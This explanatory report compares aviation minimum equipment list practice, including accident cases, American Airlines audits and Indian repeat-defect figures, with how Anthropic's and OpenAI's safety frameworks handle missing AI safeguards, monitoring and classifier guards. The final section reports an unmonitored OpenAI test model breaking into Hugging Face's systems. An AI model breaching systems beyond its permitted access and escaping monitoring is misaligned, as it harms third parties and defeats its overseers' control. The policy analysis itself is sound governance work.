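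| Type of failure | Accident | What the list allowed | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List ignored | Air Canada 143 | One processor channel out, but not all the gauges | A list that everyone knows is binding, and a clear record of the fault |
| Procedure misapplied | TAM 3054 | One reverser locked out, with both levers moved together | Training, a warning for a misplaced lever, or a ban at short runways |
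| Symptom deferred without diagnosis | Spanair 5022 | Flight without probe heating | Finding out why the heater was on, or testing the systems that share its relay |
| Recurrence outside the list | Indonesia AirAsia 8501 | Not tested, because staff cleared the fault each time | Counting repeats and treating them as one defect |

The Spanair entry is less certain than the others. Staff deferred a symptom without finding its cause, but it is unproven whether this hid the warning's failure.

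The types also overlap. The gauges on the Air Canada aircraft had already gone blank on 5 July, more than two weeks before the accident, and Yaremko knew how to restore them because he had dealt with the problem then. Lockwood found that engineers at headquarters might have been following the processor's history, but nobody had passed it on to the mechanics who handled the aircraft from day to day. If Ouellet had known that pulling the breaker had restored the gauges before, he might have left it pulled.

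Shorter repair deadlines would have made little difference in three of the four cases. The Air Canada deferral was less than a day old, the Spanair crew took off about an hour after turning back, and AirAsia's fault had no deadline. Only TAM's deferral had been open long enough for a shorter limit to matter. A three-day limit starting on 13 July would have expired at the end of 16 July, the day before the crash, unless the airline had extended it. The engineering calculations concentrate on how long an item stays broken, but these accidents depended mostly on what people believed about the fault and what they did next.

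Good records would have helped more. Lockwood thought it reasonable to suppose that a few extra words in the Edmonton logbook, saying that the gauges worked again with the breaker out, might have stopped the whole sequence. At AirAsia, there were 23 entries, but nobody drew the right conclusion from them.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write reports only about flights that end badly, so their reports leave out most successful deferrals. The Air Canada aircraft had a processor channel deferred when it flew from Edmonton to Montreal, and it arrived without incident. The fuel check was correct, and the crew knew how to convert litres to kilograms. Investigators described that flight only because the next crew ran out of fuel. TAM likewise flew its A320 for four days with the reverser locked out before anything went wrong.

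Accident reports alone aren't enough to calculate the risk of deferrals, because the calculation also requires the number of flights that leave with something deferred. Suppose there were ten accidents in 10 million flights, six of them on aircraft with an open deferral. The accident reports would be the same whether 4 million or 6 million of the flights had open deferrals. If 4 million did, their accident rate would be 1.5 per million, more than double the 0.67 per million for the other flights. If 6 million did, both groups would have a rate of 1 per million.

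The same reasoning applies to Air India 171. If many aircraft in a fleet have deferred defects on any given day, many of the aircraft that crash will also have them, whatever the cause of the crash.

Even a true difference between the two groups might not be caused by the deferrals. Older aircraft and badly run airlines probably have more deferred items and may also have more accidents for other reasons. Lockwood blamed Air Canada's poor communication, small stock of spare parts and inadequate training, and CENIPA criticised TAM's management during its rapid growth. Such weaknesses can leave more defects open and also make crews more likely to mishandle them.

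The reports don't rank causes either. CENIPA separated confirmed factors from possible ones, but stated that this implied nothing about their relative importance. Its report therefore doesn't show whether the locked-out reverser mattered more than the wet runway, the missing warning or the co-pilot's inexperience.

The closest these cases come to a wider count is the estimate of two illegal reliefs a month at Air Canada, or about 24 departures a year that the list prohibited. The inquiry heard of no other accident like Gimli, but that does not show that the practice was safe, because 24 flights a year are far too few to reveal a risk of one in 10,000. The estimate also covers only cases that appeared in the airline's daily summaries to headquarters, and it excludes permitted deferrals, which were presumably much more common.

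A proper comparison would need the airlines' records of every deferral, matched to flights and outcomes. Regulators could ask for these records, but in its guidance the FAA asks US airlines to report only extensions.

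## What audits, penalties and staff reports show about misuse

No public record shows how often US airlines misuse their minimum equipment lists (MELs). The evidence comes from audits, inspections, penalty cases and complaints, most of which began because someone already suspected a problem.

### Forms of misuse

The FAA considers an aircraft unairworthy if its airline breaks any condition of the MEL, so some misuse is plainly illegal. Other misuse stays within every written limit but defeats the system's purpose of getting defects repaired.

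| Form of misuse | What happens | How an inspector could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun | The airline flies the aircraft after the repair interval has ended | Compare deadlines with flight dates |
| Wrong entry | Staff defer an item that the MEL leaves out, or use the entry for a different fault | Compare the log with the MEL |
| Skipped procedure | Staff omit an (M) or (O) procedure or do it wrongly | Check sign-offs for (M) steps; (O) steps may leave no trace except in flight data |
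| Restarted clock | Staff clear a fault without fixing it, then defer it again with a new deadline | Count how often the same fault returns |
| Routine extensions | The airline extends deadlines that it could have met | Compare extension reports with parts orders |
| Late recording | Pilots keep a fault out of the log until the aircraft reaches a maintenance base | Compare where pilots record faults with where flights end |

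Restarting the repair interval can keep an item out of service for longer than extending it would. Suppose an airline records a category C fault on 1 March, so the deadline is the end of 11 March. A mechanic clears the fault that day after a ground test, but the fault returns on the 12th. The new interval ends on 22 March. If the same thing happens once more, the third interval ends on 2 April. By then the item has been unreliable or broken for 33 days, but the airline has missed no deadline and reported no extension. One full extension would have ended on 21 March, and the airline would have reported it to the FAA.

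The mechanic may have believed each time that the repair had worked. An intermittent fault and a deliberate trick can leave identical log entries, so an inspector who finds this pattern has found a problem, but not necessarily deliberate misuse.

Late recording is harder to detect. Pilots may be tempted to delay an entry that would strand the aircraft at an airport with no mechanic. Statistics could reveal these delays. If a quarter of an airline's flights end at its maintenance bases, roughly a quarter of the faults that pilots report should come from those flights. If 70% do, pilots are probably waiting to record faults until they reach a base.

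### Deferrals at American Airlines

In February 2008, someone complained to the FAA and its parent, the US Department of Transportation (DOT), that American Airlines' aircraft were becoming less reliable. The 10 allegations included a rise in deferrals and abuse of the MEL. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight of American Airlines' Maintenance Programs* (2010) then examined how well the FAA had been overseeing the airline.

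On an average day in 2004, American had 298 deferrals open. In the first five months of 2008 it had 394, an increase of 32%. Deferrals per aircraft rose more, from 0.42 to 0.60, or 43%, which implies that the fleet had shrunk. By November 2009 the total had fallen to 254, well below the 2004 figure, but the number per aircraft had only returned to its 2004 level.

A count of open deferrals depends on how many the airline starts each day and how long each one lasts. If American's deferrals lasted five days on average in 2004, it was starting about 60 a day. The count could have reached 394 if American started 79 a day, or if it still started 60 but each lasted 6.6 days. More new deferrals would suggest that more equipment was failing or that mechanics were deferring more readily, while longer deferrals would suggest slow repairs, perhaps because parts were scarce. The complainant alleged that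 American had cut its stock of spares, but that is not among the four allegations the auditors listed as confirmed.

The FAA's inspectors could not have told these explanations apart, because they tracked only the total and did not look at which parts the airline was deferring or why.

Other figures in the audit suggest that equipment was failing more often. Cancellations, diversions and other delays rose from 3.9 per 100 departures in January 2004 to 5.8 in December 2008. If mechanics had only become more willing to defer repairs, delays should have fallen, because mechanics usually defer repairs to avoid delays. The auditors also found that all nine aircraft systems named in the complaint had become less reliable. On American's MD-80s, for example, the nose landing gear failed to retract 27 times in 2008, up from eight in 2005. American told the auditors that it had since changed how it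 maintained the gear and that results had improved.

The auditors found no immediate threat to flights and acknowledged that a rise in deferrals does not necessarily mean more risk. The FAA sets no limit on how many repairs an airline may defer. The auditors were worried that nobody had checked which types of item were being deferred, because a check might have revealed a fault across a whole fleet or an airline that was putting off maintenance to save money.

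The FAA gave the allegation of abuse even less attention. In March 2008, its principal maintenance inspector for American told senior managers that the complainant had supplied no data to support the allegation, and the local office did not pursue it. The FAA required an inspection of American's MEL programme every five years, and by then one was two years overdue. Inspectors completed it in May, almost seven years after the last. The whole recorded rise in deferrals had therefore taken place between two inspections. The FAA also sent a second team from outside the local office, but that team spent one weekend reviewing the first team's work and skipped four of the 10 allegations, including this one.

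The FAA replied that it had already found most of the problems itself, including the high number of open deferrals. The auditors answered that the FAA had acted only after they briefed its officials. The FAA agreed to track the types of items that American deferred and to look for the causes of any significant increase.

### A valve replaced six times

In September 2007, an engine on an American Airlines MD-80 caught fire soon after takeoff from St Louis. The fire damaged the hydraulic system and disabled the rudder, and the nose gear did not come down on the first attempt to land. The crew landed on the second attempt, and none of the 143 people aboard was hurt.

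In the 13 days before that flight, mechanics had replaced the left engine's starter valve six times, and the engine still would not start normally. American had a Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System, which the FAA requires of some airlines, to detect such patterns. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this system had missed the repeated failures, and that finding them could have prevented the fire. The FAA disagreed that the system was to blame. FAA inspectors should have examined the system every six months, but for two years between 2005 and 2007 they reviewed only the written policies.

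Mechanics kept treating the recurring valve problem as a new one, as happened with the rudder fault on the AirAsia aircraft that crashed in 2014. The valve problem recurred over a much shorter period, so the pattern should have been easier to notice.

A later audit of the same airline suggests that the FAA was still not insisting that the causes of maintenance problems be found. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) concluded that the FAA lacked effective controls to ensure that American's corrective actions addressed root causes. In 171 of the 185 cases sampled (92%), FAA inspectors had accepted an analysis that missed the root cause, according to Aviación al Día (2021), an aviation news site. These cases were breaches of maintenance rules in general, so the 92% is not a rate of repeat defects. But a defect is more likely to recur if its cause is not corrected.

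Auditors have also criticised the FAA's oversight of maintenance at Southwest, Allegiant and, most recently, United. Fortune (2026) reported that the agency had too few inspectors to monitor United's large fleet effectively, lost staff at a high rate and sometimes inspected remotely when it should have visited. An understaffed office is likely to put off comparing records, which is slow but reveals most MEL misuse.

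The American audit shows that a large airline's deferrals could rise by a third without the regulator finding out why. Auditors do not choose airlines at random, and this audit began with a complaint, so it cannot show whether other airlines were better or worse.

### Penalties and self-disclosure

In August 2008, the FAA proposed a $4.1 million civil penalty against American for misusing an MEL to return an aircraft to service. The airline disputed the penalty, and the case was still open in December 2009. The FAA said it had proposed about $4.4 million in penalties over American's maintenance in the two years to February 2010, so this case seems to account for nearly all of that amount. Because the penalty concerned one aircraft, it is weak evidence of how often the airline broke the rules.

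American also reported its own improper use of an MEL at least 13 times between January 2007 and the end of the audit. In one case, staff had deferred a navigation component that was not on the list. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the FAA can waive the penalty if an airline discloses a problem and develops a comprehensive way to stop it recurring.

Thirteen is very few compared with the number of deferrals. If each deferral lasted ten days on average, an airline with 300 open at a time would start about 30 a day, or more than 30,000 in three years. Misuse may have been that rare, or American may have failed to notice or disclose most of it. An airline has the strongest incentive to disclose a problem when it expects the FAA to find it anyway, and it has little reason to expect that when inspectors visit the MEL programme once in seven years.

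### SE019, a reminder to follow the list

The US airline industry and the FAA had already tried to improve compliance. SKYbrary's *SE019* (2022) describes a measure to reduce approach and landing accidents by directing airlines to follow MEL policy and procedures strictly. The FAA carried it out by reminding inspectors, in a bulletin apparently from 1998, that airlines' manuals must contain instructions on the conditions and limits in the MEL. The agency later moved this guidance into its general handbook for inspectors.

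The emphasis on landing makes sense because deferred thrust reversers, brakes and spoilers all change what a crew must do in the last minute of a flight, as a deferred reverser did for the TAM pilots at Congonhas. Pilots can do little with a condition in a maintenance document unless their own manual explains how to meet it.

SKYbrary lists the measure as completed because the FAA issued its guidance. That doesn't show that crews or mechanics changed their behaviour, and American's disclosures came about ten years later. Strict compliance also doesn't prevent repair deadlines from restarting, because staff can follow the list exactly each time a fault returns.

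### Repeat defects in India

India has published more figures on repeat defects than on deferrals. By July 2022, its regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), had noticed that a rising number of aircraft were leaving under an MEL. According to Business Standard, the DGCA's spot checks also found that staff were misidentifying the causes of defects and that airlines had too few certifying staff when several flights arrived or left close together. These findings may reflect a single problem, since an engineer with three aircraft to release in an hour may have time to defer a fault but not to find its cause.

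In June 2025, a week after the Air India crash at Ahmedabad, two DGCA teams made further checks at night and in the early morning at major airports, including Delhi and Mumbai. In a statement reproduced by Aviation & Defence Universe (2025), the regulator reported multiple cases of repeated defects and blamed ineffective monitoring and inadequate repairs. The Week's *DGCA finds various defects in aviation ecosystem during surveillance at major airports* (2025) adds that the regulator named no airlines and gave those responsible seven days to take corrective action. That may be enough time to replace a part, but fixing the way an airline monitors its defects would normally take longer.

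India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told parliament that July that Indian airlines already had to record and investigate every defect, however minor, and report serious ones to the DGCA immediately. After the crash, the DGCA drafted tighter rules. According to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, the draft defines a defect as repetitive if it occurs three times within 15 flight cycles (each one take-off and landing) despite attempts to fix it.

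That window is short, because an aircraft that makes five flights a day completes 15 cycles in three days. The AirAsia rudder fault came back every 16 days on average, or about every 80 flights at that rate, so most of its 23 occurrences would not have met the definition. The fault might have met it late in the year, when it was returning faster. Even American's starter valve could have failed to meet it on such an aircraft, because mechanics replaced the valve about every two days and three failures would have spanned more than 20 flights. A longer window would catch more of these faults, but it would also produce more false alarms from unrelated failures of the same part.

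In February 2026 the government gave parliament the number of aircraft on which the DGCA had identified repeat defects since January 2025. Editorji's *Nearly 72% of Air India Group's 267 planes identified for repetitive defects* (2026) and Outlook Business' *DGCA Audit Finds Repetitive Defects in 377 Aircraft* reported the figures by airline:

| Airline | Aircraft analysed | Aircraft with repeat defects | Share |
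|---|---|---|---|
| IndiGo | 405 | 148 | 37% |
| Air India | 166 | 137 | 83% |
| Air India Express | 101 | 54 | 53% |
| SpiceJet | 43 | 16 | 37% |
| Akasa Air | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Alliance Air | 7 | 8 | – |
| Total | 754 | 377 | 50% |

The table lists eight defective aircraft out of seven for Alliance Air, which is impossible, yet the official totals add up only if both numbers are included. The error is too small to affect the other airlines' figures, but it suggests that nobody checked the table closely.

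The 50% may be less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every aircraft that had even one repeat defect in 13 months. If every aircraft had a 5% chance of a repeat defect each month, about half would have at least one in that time. Air India's 83% corresponds to a monthly chance of about 12.5%, still well over twice the average.

Air India said its numbers were higher because it had checked its whole fleet out of caution. One of its executives added that most of the defects were in category D, such as seats, tray tables and seat-back screens, and did not affect safety. *Over 80 Per Cent Of Air India Aircraft Audited In 2025 Flagged* (Gajara, 2026) reports that officials made a similar point about Indian airlines in general. This is plausible, since an airline with a screen at every seat has more equipment that can break. But the figures above do not distinguish tray-table defects from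 flight-control defects, so they cannot be used to test the explanation. A breakdown by repair category would show whether it is right, and the executive's answer implies that Air India has one.

### The Delhi–Tokyo flights

On 29 December 2025 the DGCA also issued a show-cause notice over Air India flights between Delhi and Tokyo, requiring the recipients to explain why they should not face enforcement action. Sharma (2025) reported in *Aviation regulator sends notice to Air India for flying aircraft* that the aircraft, a Boeing 787, had shown faults in the same systems on five earlier flights. The regulator alleged that the pilots knew this when they accepted the aircraft, and that they did not properly understand the MEL's limits or how the affected systems depended on one another.

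On 28 June 2025, the crew of the return flight from Tokyo allegedly skipped a procedure, failing to meet the (O) conditions for a recirculation fan. NDTV's *Air India Pilots Issued Show Cause Notice For Operating Boeing Dreamliner* adds that on one of the flights the crew received several system alerts and someone noticed a smell like smoke near a door. Another time, faults in heating and cooling systems covered by the MEL reportedly led to a diversion to Kolkata. The pilots had 14 days to respond to the notice.

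The hardest task the crew allegedly failed to do was to assess the combined effect of several inoperative systems. A captain preparing for a long flight has much less time and information for that judgement than the airline's engineers.

Amit Singh, who runs the Safety Matters Foundation in India, blamed Air India's culture rather than the crew. He accused the airline of flying aircraft with known defects while keeping its paperwork in order, and complained that pilots then take the blame. The captain had the authority to refuse the aircraft. But the airline already had log entries from five earlier flights, and its maintenance staff were better placed than the crew to see that the faults were connected.

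The Pioneer's *DGCA logs 889 serious technical defects in flights last year* (2026) reports that the DGCA brought 42 enforcement cases against airlines and maintenance companies in 2025, up from 31 in 2024 and one in 2021. These cases cover safety violations of all kinds, and the increase may mean that airlines are behaving worse or that the DGCA is enforcing the rules more strictly.

### High counts and honest reporting

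The Indian government has published two series of figures on technical faults, with opposite trends. The February 2026 figures show a fall from 448 in 2023 to 353 in 2025, as Gajara reported. The August figures show serious defects rising from 487 to 889 over the same years, according to The Pioneer. The two series cannot measure the same thing, because Air India alone had 398 significant defects in 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Air India Group accounted for nearly 40% of defects* (2026), more than the February total for all airlines combined.

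Comparisons between airlines are also difficult. Telangana Today's *352 significant flight defects reported till June; DGCA issued 382 safety notices* (2026) gives a national total for the first half of 2026 that includes 152 defects reported by Akasa Air, one of the smaller airlines, and 47 by IndiGo. If the number of aircraft that the DGCA had analysed by February is a rough guide to fleet size, Akasa reported almost five significant defects per aircraft and IndiGo one for every nine, which makes Akasa's rate about 40 times IndiGo's.

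Akasa's chief executive, Vinay Dube, said the high figure reflected a strong culture of reporting, according to the Free Press Journal's *Akasa Air CEO Defends 152 Reported Technical Defects*. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the repeat-defect figures give it some support. The DGCA found repeat defects on 44% of Akasa's aircraft and 37% of IndiGo's, and that gap would probably have been much wider if Akasa's aircraft broke down 40 times as often. Much of the difference in reported defects therefore likely comes from what each airline chooses to report.

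Air India's own figures changed just as sharply, from 398 in 2025 to 46 in the first six months of 2026, a drop of about three-quarters in the monthly rate. Better maintenance might explain some of that, but so might a change in what the airline counts as significant.

Southwest Airlines and its mechanics argued publicly over the same kind of ambiguity. In February 2019, the airline declared an operational emergency because mechanics were taking an unusually large number of aircraft out of service. The airline was in long-running contract talks with the mechanics' union, the Aircraft Mechanics Fraternal Association, and sued the union, alleging that members were disrupting operations to gain leverage. The union denied this, saying that its members were doing their jobs and that the airline was trying to divert attention from its own safety problems.

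The number of write-ups could not show which side was right. Checking that the faults were real would not have settled it either, because mechanics can deliberately slow an airline down by recording real defects that they would normally let pass. If they did that, the lower counts from before the dispute understated the number of defects.

Confidential reports can reveal what a logbook leaves out, such as pressure to keep a fault unrecorded. In the US, pilots, mechanics and dispatchers can send them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. But NASA does not verify most of the reports, and the people who file them are not a random sample. A hundred reports of skipped MEL procedures would show that people believe it happens, but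 could not be used to estimate how often.

### Deferral counts and accidents

American Airlines had gone eight years without a fatal accident when the auditors published their findings in 2010, and that period includes the years in which its deferrals per aircraft rose by 43%. Fatal accidents are too rare for such a short record to show whether the extra deferrals were harmless.

Suppose an airline has 650 aircraft that each make four flights a day, and normally has one fatal accident per 5 million flights. From January 2004 to May 2008 it would make about 4.2 million flights, with a 43% chance of no fatal accident. If extra deferrals doubled the risk throughout, that chance would still be 19%. A record without fatal accidents over those years would therefore be only slightly more than twice as likely at the normal risk as at double the risk.

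Researchers would learn more by comparing flights with and without deferred items on events that happen often enough to count, such as diversions or smoke in the cabin. The broad measure that the DOT Office of Inspector General used for American would be unsuitable because it includes delays and cancellations. Deferrals prevent many of those, so an airline that deferred too many repairs could score better than one that stopped to make them.

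## What AI developers' safety frameworks say about missing safeguards

Companies that develop advanced AI publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company might have to add a filter for its answers before releasing it. A required safeguard is a protection that the company must have in place, under a framework or a law, before it trains, uses or releases a model. Safeguards can fail or arrive late, just as aircraft parts can, and the company then has to decide whether to go ahead without them.

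Two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have detailed safety frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

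### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy consisted mainly of promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

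Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards held the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic also promised to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels if it could not put the required safeguards in place at once. This was close to the idea behind a minimum equipment list (MEL), because it allowed for a required item to be missing temporarily and required something to compensate.

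The current policy has no equivalent promise. It distinguishes between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic can therefore fall short of its recommendation without breaking its policy.

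Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

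Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Airlines would face the same problem if each wrote its own rules, because an airline that grounded an aircraft would lose passengers to one that didn't. Aviation regulators largely prevent this by setting the same limits for every airline.

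Anthropic considered keeping its old promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's intent. However, it also credited the old requirements with motivating it to develop better filters against weapons-related content. Its new policy relies more on nonbinding public goals, and it is too early to know whether these will motivate it as strongly.

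The table compares the current frameworks with the US system for airlines.

| Question | Airline MEL | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the exception listed in advance? | Yes, item by item | Only for trusted users | Only if a rival has weaker safeguards |
| Who outside the company approves it? | The FAA | Nobody | Nobody |
| What must the company do instead? | Meet the conditions in the entry | Try to avoid significantly more risk from lasting changes | Stay more protective than the rival |
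| When does it expire? | Usually after 3, 10 or 120 days | No date | No date |
| Can the company extend it? | Once, for B and C items | No deadline to extend | No deadline to extend |
| Does the company log it? | Yes, every time | Yes, if noteworthy | It documents safeguard decisions |
| Does the company report it? | Extensions, to the FAA | Noteworthy changes, to the public | Yes, to the public |

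### Exceptions listed in advance

Anthropic's policy makes its clearest exception for trusted users, who are exempt from classifier guards (filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content). A vaccine researcher, for example, might need answers that the filters would block. The policy does not specify who qualifies or which filters Anthropic may switch off for them.

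Under OpenAI's framework, the company can meet the safeguard requirement by restricting a model to trusted users. It can argue that a release is safe because the model refuses harmful requests, because monitoring would catch misuse in time, or because the people with access will not misuse it. If the last argument is good enough, the framework does not require a filter for those users.

OpenAI's framework says it may lower its own requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Under these conditions, OpenAI could lower its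 requirements to just above the other developer's level. An airline can't relax its requirements because a competitor flies with more broken equipment.

Neither company could easily list its other exceptions, because neither has a fixed list of safeguards. OpenAI gives examples of suitable protections but warns against treating them as a checklist. Anthropic used to define levels of safeguards with specific controls, but now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to specify the argument about risk that a developer must be able to make.

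This flexibility helps when the technology changes every few months, but it makes a missing safeguard harder to recognise. A mechanic can count the working radars on a 737, but when a developer loses one of its monitoring systems, someone has to decide whether the whole argument for safety still holds. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good argument.

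### Approval from outside the company

Neither framework requires a regulator to approve a missing safeguard. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already create.

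At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The leadership also appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions.

Outside reviewers have a growing role. Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report assessing its models. It must obtain an external review if the report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can ask for a review at other times and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, but they cannot stop a release. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and how well its models behave as intended. OpenAI's *Our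 first phase of embedded assessments* describes this as independent evaluation, which differs from an FAA inspector's power to withhold a signature.

Anthropic suggests in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems, and whether the justifications are good enough.

The new laws do not appear to have created such a body. In its account of how it complies with them, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI assesses that risk itself and decides whether to accept it. It may consult outside experts but does not promise to do so every time.

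### What the company must do instead

For trusted users, Anthropic has described conditions similar to those in an MEL entry. In plans from October 2024, which remain on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) proposed to check how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its work would be before adjusting the normal safeguards, and called this vetting a "compensating control". The plans were explicitly non-binding, but the policy that took effect that month required a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users.

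The current policy is vaguer about other gaps. If Anthropic departs from the practices in a Risk Report, it should make a strong attempt to ensure that the change does not significantly increase the risk. This applies to ongoing changes, "as opposed to temporary" ones. MELs do almost the opposite, placing their strictest conditions on temporary faults. A short gap in an AI safeguard can also have permanent effects, because a thief who copies a model while its security is down for a week still has the copy afterward.

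If safeguards are weak before a release, OpenAI's advisory group can recommend stronger ones or different release conditions, such as giving fewer people access. The framework is less clear about safeguards that fail after release. OpenAI promises to check the evidence and review whether its protections are still sufficient, but the framework does not require it to restrict the model in the meantime.

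For the most dangerous models, which OpenAI rates as Critical, the rule is stricter than anything in an MEL. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, and the framework lists no alternative measures that would let it continue. But OpenAI could specify the safeguards, and so end the halt, long before they work. It then needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, as judged by the advisory group and leadership.

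OpenAI adopted a much more precise rule in August 2026 for alarms from its internal monitoring. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Like an aircraft maintenance instruction, the rule tells staff what to do by default and how long they have. But OpenAI gave no similar instruction for a failure of the monitoring itself.

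### Expiry and extension

Anthropic sets no end date for a trusted user's exemption, and OpenAI sets no deadline for restoring safeguards it has lowered because of a rival. A repair deadline might make little sense for trusted users, because nothing is broken. Their exemption is more like permission to fly without a landing light, which applies only during the day. A user's circumstances can also change, but Anthropic's policy does not specify how often the company should check them.

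Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it develops a model that can largely automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would have to wait until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its significant lead. The requirement can therefore end before the safeguards are ready, whereas under an MEL the requirement for working equipment returns when the deferral expires. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, a different promise requires Anthropic to match or exceed them.

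The legal duties OpenAI describes include deadlines for reviewing documents, but none for restoring a safeguard. OpenAI must decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and must reassess its compliance framework at least once a year. If it finds that it is not following the EU code, it will write and carry out a remediation plan, with no stated time limit.

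OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. These could serve the same purpose as the rule that ends a 737's ten-day radar deferral if the reactive windshear warning fails. Whether they do depends on how precisely OpenAI writes them and whether anyone watches for them.

Since these exceptions have no deadlines, the companies do not need rules for extending them. Anthropic's policy did set a deadline for model evaluations, and in 2024 the company finished a set of them three days after the three-month interval had ended. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the extra days had produced better evaluations and that it wanted to avoid rushed work. An airline with an equally good argument for a longer repair interval would have to convince the FAA.

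Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the trust. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes only clarified the policy, and one gave the trust more power over external reviews. But because Anthropic can change the policy, it has less need for exceptions to it.

### Records and reports

Anthropic must either follow the practices described in its Risk Reports or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations, including temporary deviations. The company decides which are noteworthy, whereas an airline must log every deferral.

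Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, and each may be up to 30 days out of date when it appears. If a safeguard failed the day after one report's cut-off date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months. An airline would have to repair a ten-day item long before then, but US airlines do not have to tell the public about their deferrals. Under its policy, Anthropic therefore promises more public disclosure than US airlines must provide, though much later and in less detail than a maintenance log.

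Anthropic's employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and to someone other than the officer who runs it. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If the company confirms a breach involving a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on noncompliance, which added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

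OpenAI keeps a record of the reports its advisory group receives and of the group's decisions and reasons. It publishes information about the safeguards on major releases that exceed its High threshold, the level below Critical, but may summarise or withhold some of it. It also promises to track and investigate concerns that employees raise about possible violations.

As OpenAI describes them, its reports to governments mainly concern incidents. The company examines each safety incident to decide whether the law requires a report. A safeguard could be out of action for a week without causing a reportable incident. The EU code comes closer to covering this, because OpenAI must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The failure of an important safeguard could do that. OpenAI must also publish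 material changes to its compliance framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

Developers may eventually produce more safety documentation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make the arguments as rigorous as those in aviation.

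### What OpenAI did in 2026

The frameworks record what companies promise to do, which may differ from what they do. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

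It is unclear whether this broke the Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use. Monitoring is suggested but not compulsory, and a test might not count as large-scale use. An inspector who found a 737 flying without weather radar could look up the radar's entry in the minimum equipment list and see whether the airline had met the conditions, but there is no such entry for the missing monitor.

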